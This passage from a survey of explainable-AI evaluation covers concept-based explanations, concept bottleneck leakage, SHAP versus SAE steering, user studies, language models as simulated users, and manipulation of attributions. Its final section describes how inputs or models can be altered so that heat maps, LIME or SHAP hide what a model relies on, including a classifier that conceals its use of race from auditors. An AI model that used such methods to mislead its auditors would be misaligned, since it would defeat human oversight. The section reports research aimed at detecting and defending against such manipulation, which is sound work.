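Concept explanations also depend on which labelled images are used to produce them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene classifier with two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. A method that names neurons after the concepts they respond to gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Some of these differences may arise because the collections contain different objects. The comparison of CAVs, however, used the same 32 concepts for both collections. The average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors, one from each collection, was still below 0.1, although the vectors detected their concepts well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in how often things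 appear in each collection. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all harder to learn than "bathroom". A network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by way of objects that it recognises less reliably.

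Even the choice of contrast examples can change what a vector means. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted vectors for signs that doctors use. With random skin images as contrast, the classifiers used to fit the vectors were only 50–65% accurate. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but vectors for opposite signs were often the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other.

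A likely reason is that both vectors start from the same contrast images. Suppose visible vessels raise one activation by 2, while regularity changes another by +1 or −1. The vectors are then (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and both mostly represent visible vessels. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores, even though many TCAV scores agreed across layers and irregular signs counted towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

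These studies suggest several checks before anyone relies on a TCAV score:

- Compute vectors in several layers, and draw no conclusion if the scores point in opposite directions.
- Compare the vectors of related concepts. Opposites should not be the most similar pair.
- Map where in the image the vector has its largest values. In the melanoma network, the vector for "dark borders" was concentrated at the top. Adding flipped copies of the examples raised its accuracy, though it barely changed the map.
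- Take the examples from data that resemble the network's training data, and use concepts that are easy to learn.
- Check whether the vector responds to the part of the image that contains the concept, and whether it still works when the image is altered. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that methods that ignore a concept's position, or align the vector with its location, gave better results here.

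### Concept scores that reveal the class

A concept bottleneck model computes its output from scores for named concepts, but those scores can also contain information beyond the concepts, a fault known as leakage. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concepts as named.

Suppose a model has to distinguish horses from zebras using only the concept "four legs". Both animals have four legs, so a correct yes-or-no value for the concept can't help tell them apart. But the model's first stage passes a score to the second stage instead. If the score is 0.95 for zebras and 0.73 for horses, both scores correctly indicate four legs, and the second stage can identify every animal by checking whether its score is above 0.84.

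Joint training encourages this because it minimises the class error plus λ times the concept error. With the usual logarithmic loss, if the model gives both animals a score of 0.95, the concept loss is 0.05 and the class loss is 0.69, because the model can only guess the class. If it gives zebras 0.95 and horses 0.73, the average concept loss rises to 0.18, but the class loss can fall almost to zero. For λ = 1, the total drops from 0.74 to about 0.18. The different scores would increase the total only if λ were above 5, and the model could then use scores that are closer together.

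Leakage can also make a correct intervention cause a wrong prediction. Suppose the model gives a horse a score of 0.73 for "four legs". If a user confirms that the horse has four legs and sets the score to 1, the model then predicts "zebra".

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays, meaning that a concept's score carried information about the grade beyond the concept's true value. They trained models with one concept each and compared them with predictors that received the concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the joint models had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictors. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single score could carry almost as much information about the grade as ten. The independent models,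 whose second stage had learned from true values, did about as well as the predictors.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information. For concept i, in the form that Alshami and colleagues use,

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ_i is the predicted score, c_i the true value, y the class and H(y) the uncertainty about the class. CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. For the horses and zebras, the true value carries no information about the class and the score carries all of it, so CTL is 1. A second measure detects scores that carry extra information about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues report that both measures predict well how models respond to interventions.

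A low CTL doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.002 for a model called ECBM. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the class from the image, not from its concepts.

Other measures of leakage compare accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any accuracy above the best achievable with the true concepts as leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least correlated with the class and checks whether their predicted scores predict the class better than their true values do.

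### Whether to remove leakage

The simplest remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes on only 0 or 1. Horses and zebras then both get a 1, and the second stage can no longer tell them apart. This removes the hidden signal, but accuracy falls to 50% because the list of concepts is incomplete.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most real concept lists are incomplete, so models need some leakage to be accurate. It proposes keeping the extra information but separating it from the concepts. Training adds a loss for class errors that remain after every concept is set to its true value. In the example, setting the concepts to their true values erases the difference between 0.95 and 0.73, so the model has to carry the class information elsewhere, and confirming "four legs" no longer changes the prediction from horse to zebra.

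Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model trained with the new loss and 500 additional, unnamed activations identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with very little leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five activations with the largest weights were the same in both models, compared with 2.0 without the new loss.

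This shows that accuracy and useful interventions can coexist with leakage, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the predictions. The five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unnamed activations contribute together, and the additional accuracy must come largely from information outside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. But the output of a hard bottleneck depends only on the listed concepts, so they do account for it, even when it is wrong. Choosing a hard bottleneck therefore means accepting lower accuracy in exchange for a complete, rather than partial, explanation of the model's last step.

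Other recent designs are meant to prevent leakage without a hard bottleneck. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts can influence one another and the output. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models the dependencies between concepts and tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if nothing leaks. The new model showed no sign of leakage, while an existing model that learns without concept labels leaked strongly.

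### Concept predictors that rely on the wrong region

Preventing leakage doesn't ensure that a concept's score depends on the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps for the concept predictors of bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three attribution methods they tried. This happened in both independently and jointly trained models. They caution that the attribution methods may be unsuited to bottleneck models.

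One explanation is that every bird of a species in this dataset has the same concept labels, so a network that recognises a crow by its beak can correctly predict black wings without using the wings. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports evidence for this from chest X-rays. The maps for different concepts were almost alike when all images of a class had the same labels, but differed when each image had its own. Labelling each image separately therefore seems to help, although the maps for several concepts still fell outside the area that experts had marked.

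A convincing map for a single concept can mislead. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* found that the map for a dagger-shaped bill marked the expected part of the image, but that the model used the same part to predict other concepts.

### Steering the features of a sparse autoencoder

An experimenter can test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature drives the output by changing the feature's activation (steering) and measuring how the model's output changes. This is slow for thousands of features, so it would be convenient if attribution scores could predict the result.

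Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model:

1. They ran the model on sentences from film reviews and recorded the SAE features of one layer.
2. They trained a linear classifier to predict from these features whether a sentence was positive. It was right 76% of the time.
3. They used SHAP to compute each feature's contribution to the classifier's output, averaged over 2,000 sentences.
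4. They raised the activation of 116 features, one at a time, and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

The test was repeated with a small neural network as the classifier. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the effects of steering. Importance compares their sizes, and direction also accounts for their signs.

| Classifier | Score | Importance | Direction |
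|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | the classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP was moderately good at identifying which features had large effects, but no better than chance at identifying whether they made "wonderful" more or less likely. Only the three importance values above 0.25 and the 0.41 for direction were statistically significant. The results come from one model and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed tested random samples of 20 features instead of all 116, no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

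The agreement is low partly because SHAP explained the classifier, whereas steering changed GPT-2. A feature can reliably indicate a positive review, and so matter to the classifier, without affecting which word GPT-2 predicts next.

Averaging may explain why average SHAP values predicted direction less well than the weights did in the linear case. A feature's average SHAP value in that case is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and its mean activation in a background sample. Both samples come from the same reviews, so the difference is mostly due to chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.50 in the sentences would have an average SHAP value of −0.04 if its background mean were 0.52, but +0.04 if its background mean were 0.48. The weight keeps its sign whichever sample is used. SHAP values for individual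 sentences also predicted direction better than the averages did.

When the classifier was a neural network, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, well above their correlations with the effects of steering. Comparing the attribution methods only with one another would therefore not have revealed their weaker match with steering.

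Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing a feeling, SHAP distinguished the features whose activation had changed from the others fairly well, scoring 0.79, where guessing scores 0.5. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, SHAP scored only 0.52, although GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each too little to stand out.

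## Whether people can understand and use explanations

A faithful explanation is of little use to someone who can't understand it. Researchers use "comprehensibility" to mean at least four things: how much an explanation contains, how satisfied people are with it, how well it helps them predict the model's outputs, and whether it improves their decisions. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

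### Size and complexity

One measure of complexity is the entropy of the attribution shares. Each feature's share is the size of its attribution divided by the total,

p_i = |φ_i| / Σ_j |φ_j|,

and the entropy is

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i.

The entropy H is zero when one feature gets all the credit, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when n features get equal credit. For the toy model's Shapley values (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the shares are the same three numbers, so H = 2 × 0.3665 + 0.3219 = 1.055, out of a maximum of ln 3 = 1.099. The gradient's attribution, (0, 0, 0.2), has zero entropy, so it is as simple as an attribution can be, but it may lead readers to think that the stripes don't matter.

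Entropy also does not depend on how the features are arranged. A thousand marked pixels have the same entropy whether they form one patch or are scattered across the image, although the patch is easier to understand. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses JPEG compression to measure complexity, since simple patterns compress to smaller files.

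The obvious way to measure the length of a concept explanation is to count its concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded from a study with people that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts, and that the practical limit may be lower. Koh and colleagues' bird models use 112 concepts. If all 112 contributed equally to a prediction, 32 of them would account for only 29% of it, so shortening an explanation to a readable length can make it seriously incomplete.

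Models that compare parts of a photograph with patches from training photographs, called prototypes, have the same problem. One such model, ProtoPNet, learns 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species and uses ten of them to explain each prediction. Another, ProtoTree, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree with 511 decision nodes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested both with people, but pilot studies showed that the tree was overwhelming, so participants in the final version made only the last two decisions themselves. The ProtoTree results therefore apply to a much simpler explanation than the one the model produces.

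### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. A simulatability test measures this as follows:

1. Participants study some inputs together with the model's outputs. One group also sees explanations, and a control group does not.
2. Both groups get new inputs without explanations and predict what the model will answer, even if they think the answer is wrong.
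3. The difference in accuracy between the groups measures how much the explanations helped.

Experimenters have to hide the explanations in the second step because an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. LIME, for example, shows a predicted probability, which participants could copy. Participants could also predict the output of an accurate model by answering correctly themselves. Careful experimenters therefore choose test inputs so that the model is wrong on half of them, which means someone who always gives the true label scores 50%.

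*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods on two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the first test, they studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and predicted the outputs again. In the second test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

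Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%, but by only 1 point on film reviews. A method that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. The 11-point and 9.5-point gains each had a margin of error of about 9 points. No other gain was statistically significant, even for a composite of four kinds of explanation. The study made 20 such comparisons, so about one would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no explanation helped. With such wide margins of error, the study could also have missed moderate benefits.

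Colin and colleagues object that participants in this design always see the examples first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for part of any gain. They assigned different people to each condition instead, and recruited 1,150 through an online marketplace. About 240 people per task passed the checks, or roughly 30 per condition. Each participant went through three rounds, with five training images and seven test images per round. There were three tasks:

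- Huskies and wolves: the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- Leaves: the classifier distinguished two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape.
- Foxes: the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

A method's utility is the accuracy of participants who saw its explanations divided by the accuracy of those who saw none, combined over the three rounds. In the last round of the first task, for example, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's outputs, while those who had seen no explanations correctly predicted 62.9%, a ratio of 1.34. A separate control group saw maps of visually striking areas, which a program had made without using the classifier.

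| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation. The maps made without the classifier did not help, so the gains in the first two tasks don't come merely from seeing a picture. No method helped with the foxes.

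Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps fail there because they show which parts of an image the classifier used, but not which properties of those parts mattered. As support, they found that methods were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. If the suggestion is right, concept explanations should do better, since they name properties. But Colin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with artificial images in which concept explanations did not help people identify the features that biased a model.

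The deletion measure did not predict which methods would be useful. In the two tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods were among the best by deletion score. Developers therefore can't assume that a method with a better deletion score will help users more. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion is a flawed measure of faithfulness. Complexity predicted usefulness well for huskies and wolves, where the simplest maps helped most, but the result for leaves was inconclusive.

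### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people for their opinion of an explanation is easier than testing what they learned from it. Hase and Bansal tested how well participants could predict the model and also had them rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite had the highest average ratings, although the composite had not clearly helped participants predict the model. A rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points. Ratings and accuracy may therefore be weakly related, but the ratings were not a reliable guide to usefulness.

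Ratings are even less suitable for measuring faithfulness, because raters don't know what the model used. In the earlier example of the cow on grass, they may prefer a map that marks the cow even if the model relied on the background. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite work in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and the rater's cultural background.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that most experiments with people don't first check thoroughly that the explanations are faithful, and may measure only a placebo effect. A user who trusts a system more after seeing a heat map might have reacted the same way to a random one. Researchers can detect a placebo effect with control maps like those Colin and colleagues used.

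Accurate predictions aren't proof of faithfulness either, as Rudin's example of race and the rearrest predictions illustrates.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

People who use a model have to decide whether to accept its output. An explanation should make them more likely to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. If it only makes them agree more often, it can do harm. Dembinsky and colleagues report that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

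The HIVE experiments tested whether people can use explanations to judge predictions. They involved nearly 1,000 participants and four methods: Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The experimenters hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. Participants picked correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

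The participants liked having explanations, even though the explanations did little to help them spot errors. When Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for participants to prefer it, the average answers ranged from 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague notions on fine scales, and for presenting prototypes differently from how the models use them. For example, HIVE participants did not see the numbers that show how strongly each prototype matched the image. This criticism mainly concerns the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

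The kind of explanation can matter more than whether there is one. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people classified incomes and occupations with a model's help. Only explanations that showed similar cases improved their overall performance. On the income task, people who saw which features mattered did worse on average than the control group.

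In one medical study, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a prediction model by editing its training data. One group saw information about the data, such as quality problems, a second saw SHAP scores and decision rules, and a third saw both. The third group's models improved significantly more than the others', and the group with only SHAP scores and rules came last. The study shows that explanations of a model can help people improve it when added to information about its data. The participants made no decisions about patients, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help doctors reject a wrong diagnosis.

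Concept-based explanations helped in a test on a real self-driving car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, replaced the last layer of the car's route-planning network with a concept bottleneck, which scores concepts such as "close to another vehicle" and then chooses a path from those scores. On a closed course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the reason. The display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", though no vehicle was ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place.

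In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began starting the tests at lower speeds. This caution was justified because the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen paths that would have led to a collision. Only a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

An online study then showed 120 people three such situations. Those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first belief (average rating 3.37) than those who saw a generic explanation (5.46). This is a large difference, but rejecting one mistaken belief is easier than predicting what a car will do next. Also, only 23% of the positive concept detections on held-out data were correct. The researchers call the explanations causally faithful because the planner chooses a path using only the concept scores.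 But as with other concept bottlenecks, those scores may carry information that their names don't describe.

### Language models as simulated users

Most papers on explainable AI contain no test with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched for papers with keywords related to explainability and found 18,254. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7%, reported a human study. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the search would miss studies described in other words. Nauta and colleagues found user tests in one in five papers, but counted only papers that introduced an explanation method.

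Tests with people need not be expensive, although cost is the usual reason for avoiding them. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. Doctors and other experts cost more and are harder to recruit, and lay participants may differ from the eventual users. The 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) were all students, and most used language models frequently.

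Some researchers therefore use language models in place of people. In *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a description of a classification task, the concepts that matter for each class, and some texts with the classifier's outputs. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts. With GPT-4o mini as the simulated user, testing 24,560 combinations of settings cost about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind CRAFT, ranked first among the methods for finding concepts, ahead of sparse autoencoders. Two methods did worse than no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings.

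ConSim also compared ways of describing a discovered concept. Listing the five words that activated the concept most strongly worked better than giving it a label chosen from a larger language model's suggestions. This result does not establish whether people would also do better with the word lists.

In ConSim, explanations made no clear difference when the prompts contained the real class names, apparently because the simulated user classified the texts itself and ignored the concepts. ConSim therefore also includes tests in which labels such as "Class_0" replaced names such as "surgeon", and explanations clearly helped in those tests.

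In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this remedy. They created an explanation that only names the class, for example by giving "surgeon" as the concept for Class_0. It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every real concept method because it revealed to the simulated user what each label stood for. A real method could score well for the same reason.

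They also repeated the tests with real class names, using four newer language models. Explanations brought only small gains for three of the models, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. Given only the task and the class names, the simulated users already predicted the classifier's output with over 70% accuracy on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so always giving the true label would score 50%, and reaching 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The simulated users evidently tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, even without learning anything about it.

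For the class "dentist", one method offered supporting words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against the class. The simulated user's average score was 0.712 with either method. Explanations made more difference for labels that are hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance". The four models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason at length before answering. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve the task better without them.

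Simulated users may agree with each other but not with people, and the ConSim team acknowledges that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same way. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) compared seven language models with the participants in an earlier experiment. The participants had rated explanations of an app's judgements about drivers' alcohol levels and the safety of chemicals, then predicted further judgements. The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. They matched people on predicting the judgements but did worst at reproducing how confident people felt.

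In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny and colleagues adapted five human studies for 14 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. The models' results had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results, ranging from 0.51 to 0.76 across studies. But a correlation of this size can mean little for a single model and study, because three of the studies ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three conditions has a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time.

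A language model that simulates a user can rank explanations correctly even when it gets the scores wrong, provided its errors are similar for each explanation. In one human study, people learned to judge alcohol levels and scored 63.6% after one kind of explanation and 61.4% after another. A model that scored 10 points higher than people in both cases would preserve this order, but one that scored 10 points higher in the first case and 13 in the second would get 73.6% and 74.4%, reversing it. Simulated users are therefore least reliable for ranking explanations that differ little in their effect on people, as two versions of the same method often do.

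In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), 14 language models rating explanations of recommendations also disagreed with one another significantly less than 216 people did. Some of the models agreed moderately with the human ratings. The study suggests using language models to choose which explanations to test with people, and Kenny and colleagues propose something similar. This would save money, but it could exclude explanations that people would have found useful.

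## Manipulating feature attributions through the input or the model

An adversary can change a feature attribution by altering the input slightly, and the owner of a model can train it to produce misleading attributions. The predictions can stay almost the same in both cases.

### Why a gradient can turn while the score stays the same

Take a model that returns the larger of two features:

f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2).

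At (1.00, 0.99) the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first feature gets all the credit. At (0.99, 1.00) the score is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1), so changing each feature by 0.01 moves all the credit to the second. Both gradients are correct, because a small change to the smaller number doesn't affect the score. Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) switches the same way. Shapley values only move from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505), because they also count what each feature adds when the other is absent.

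Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the general case. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An adversary who moves the input along this surface keeps the score constant, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. For the function above, the surface is a line with a right-angled corner. If a surface bends like a circle of radius 0.01, a step of 0.016 along it turns the gradient by 90 degrees. For networks with smooth activation functions, they prove that

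‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q),

where p and q are nearby inputs with the same score, n is the gradient scaled to length one, λ_max is the strongest curvature of the surface in that area (100 for the circle) and d is the distance between p and q along the surface. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images can have very different gradients. ReLU networks have corners, where the curvature is infinite and the bound gives no protection.

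The toy model from the earlier sections is smooth. Lowering x2 from 1 to 0.99 raises its gradient with respect to x1 only from 0 to 0.008.

### Changing the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, were the first to show that attributions for deep networks can be manipulated through the input. They searched for small changes to a photograph that altered its attribution as much as possible without changing the predicted class. To measure the effect, they counted how many of the k highest-ranked features stayed in the top k. If 200 of the top 1,000 pixels remain, the overlap is 20%.

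They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, reduced the average overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after the change to less than 30%. Optimised changes of the same size reduced it much further. In a photograph of a trailer truck, an optimised change moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

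Top-k overlap can exaggerate a change. If the highest scores all move to neighbouring pixels, the overlap falls to zero even though the map looks the same. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The 30% figure is therefore evidence that the ranking of single pixels is unreliable, but not that noise moves a map to another object, as the optimised changes did.

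Images are vulnerable partly because they have many inputs. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 150,000 inputs, with weights of equal size that form a vector of length one. Changing every input by 0.001, with the same sign as its weight, shifts the sum by 0.39. With the 3,072 inputs of a small CIFAR-10 picture, the shift is only 0.06. Ghorbani and colleagues did find CIFAR-10 pictures harder to attack.

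Dombrowski and colleagues went further by choosing the map they wanted. They adjusted the change δ to minimise

‖h(x + δ) − t‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the attribution, t the target map and g the network's output for all classes. The first term pulls the attribution towards the target, and the second keeps the output constant. They tried this on 100 photographs for each of six attribution methods. A photograph of a dog received the map of a cat, and another image received a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". No predicted class changed, and the output typically moved by about 0.001. The calculation requires full access to the network, which a loan applicant or a patient would not normally have.

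Ghorbani and colleagues argue that these attacks show that the network is fragile, not that the attribution methods are broken. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one input, both before and after the attack. The max function supports this view, but a correct map can still mislead. A doctor who uses the map to choose a biopsy site would choose a different site after the attack, even though the image looks identical.

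### Changing the model

The owner of a model can alter the explanations of all inputs at once. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers to minimise the usual classification error plus a penalty for heat maps that differed from the ones they wanted. One goal was to make Grad-CAM highlight the frame of every picture instead of the object. By their criterion, this worked on 97% of 10,000 new images for ResNet50, 89% for VGG19 and 82% for DenseNet121. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%. They also tried to swap the maps for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures containing both. With LRP, this succeeded about 95% of the time on VGG19 but never on DenseNet121.

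Retraining might have changed what the network uses, in which case the new maps could be right. Heo and colleagues checked this for one manipulated DenseNet121 with a removal test. When they removed pixels in the order ranked by the original network's map, the manipulated network's score fell almost exactly as the original's did. Removing pixels in the order ranked by the manipulated map lowered the score less than removing them at random. The manipulated network apparently still relied on the same pixels as the original, so its new map was misleading.

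An auditor could use the same removal test to detect such a map, even without the original network. Comparing attribution methods may also help. When Heo and colleagues moved the Grad-CAM maps to the frame, the LRP maps also moved there on fewer than 6% of images. But attribution methods often disagree on models that haven't been manipulated too, so disagreement alone doesn't prove manipulation. The randomisation test doesn't protect against manipulation either, since Grad-CAM passes it.

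*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why owners have so much freedom. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. A model's scores on real data don't determine how the score changes when an input leaves that part. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the model computes

s = x1 + c(x2 − x1).

The score equals x1 for every real input, whatever c is, but the gradient is (1 − c, c). The model's owner can therefore give all the credit to x1 by setting c = 0, or to x2 by setting c = 1. The gradient correctly describes what happens when one feature changes without the other, but the two features always change together in the data.

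LIME and Kernel SHAP don't use gradients, but they run the model on artificial inputs, and a model can be built to recognise these. LIME adds noise to each column of a table. SHAP replaces some values with values from other examples, which can produce a large house with a very low price. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, combined two classifiers:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

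The first classifier, f, used only a sensitive feature such as race. The second, ψ, used a feature unrelated to the sensitive one. A third program, trained on real and artificial inputs, selected which classifier's prediction to return. Such models were built for data about defendants (from the COMPAS records), US communities and German loan applicants. The table gives the results when ψ used a single feature.

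| Data | Sensitive feature loses first place in LIME | Sensitive feature loses first place in SHAP | Agreement with f on real cases, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME made the same predictions as f on every real test case. In one example, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, although the model still based its decisions about real people on race alone.

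Deceiving SHAP was harder. When ψ combined two unrelated features, the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first in only 67% of the defendant cases and 71% of the community cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to distribute the attribution over several features. The attack on SHAP also made the model less biased in practice. An unrelated yes-or-no rule agrees with f about half the time by chance, so the model's 75% agreement with f suggests that it applied the harmless rule to roughly half of the real communities.

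LIME and SHAP can therefore describe a model accurately on the inputs they generate but miss how it behaves on real people's data. This weakness disappears if the model can't distinguish generated inputs from real ones, and one of the defences uses this fact.

### Defences and their costs

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the explanation and leave the model alone. For the explanation only, they replace each ReLU with

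softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)),

which rounds off the corner, more so for smaller β. The max function equals x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). With β = 1, its gradients at the two inputs above become (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the attack achieves almost nothing. The cost is that the attribution now describes a smoother function than the model. At (2, 1) the larger feature is not in doubt and the true gradient is (1, 0), but the smoothed one is (0.73, 0.27).

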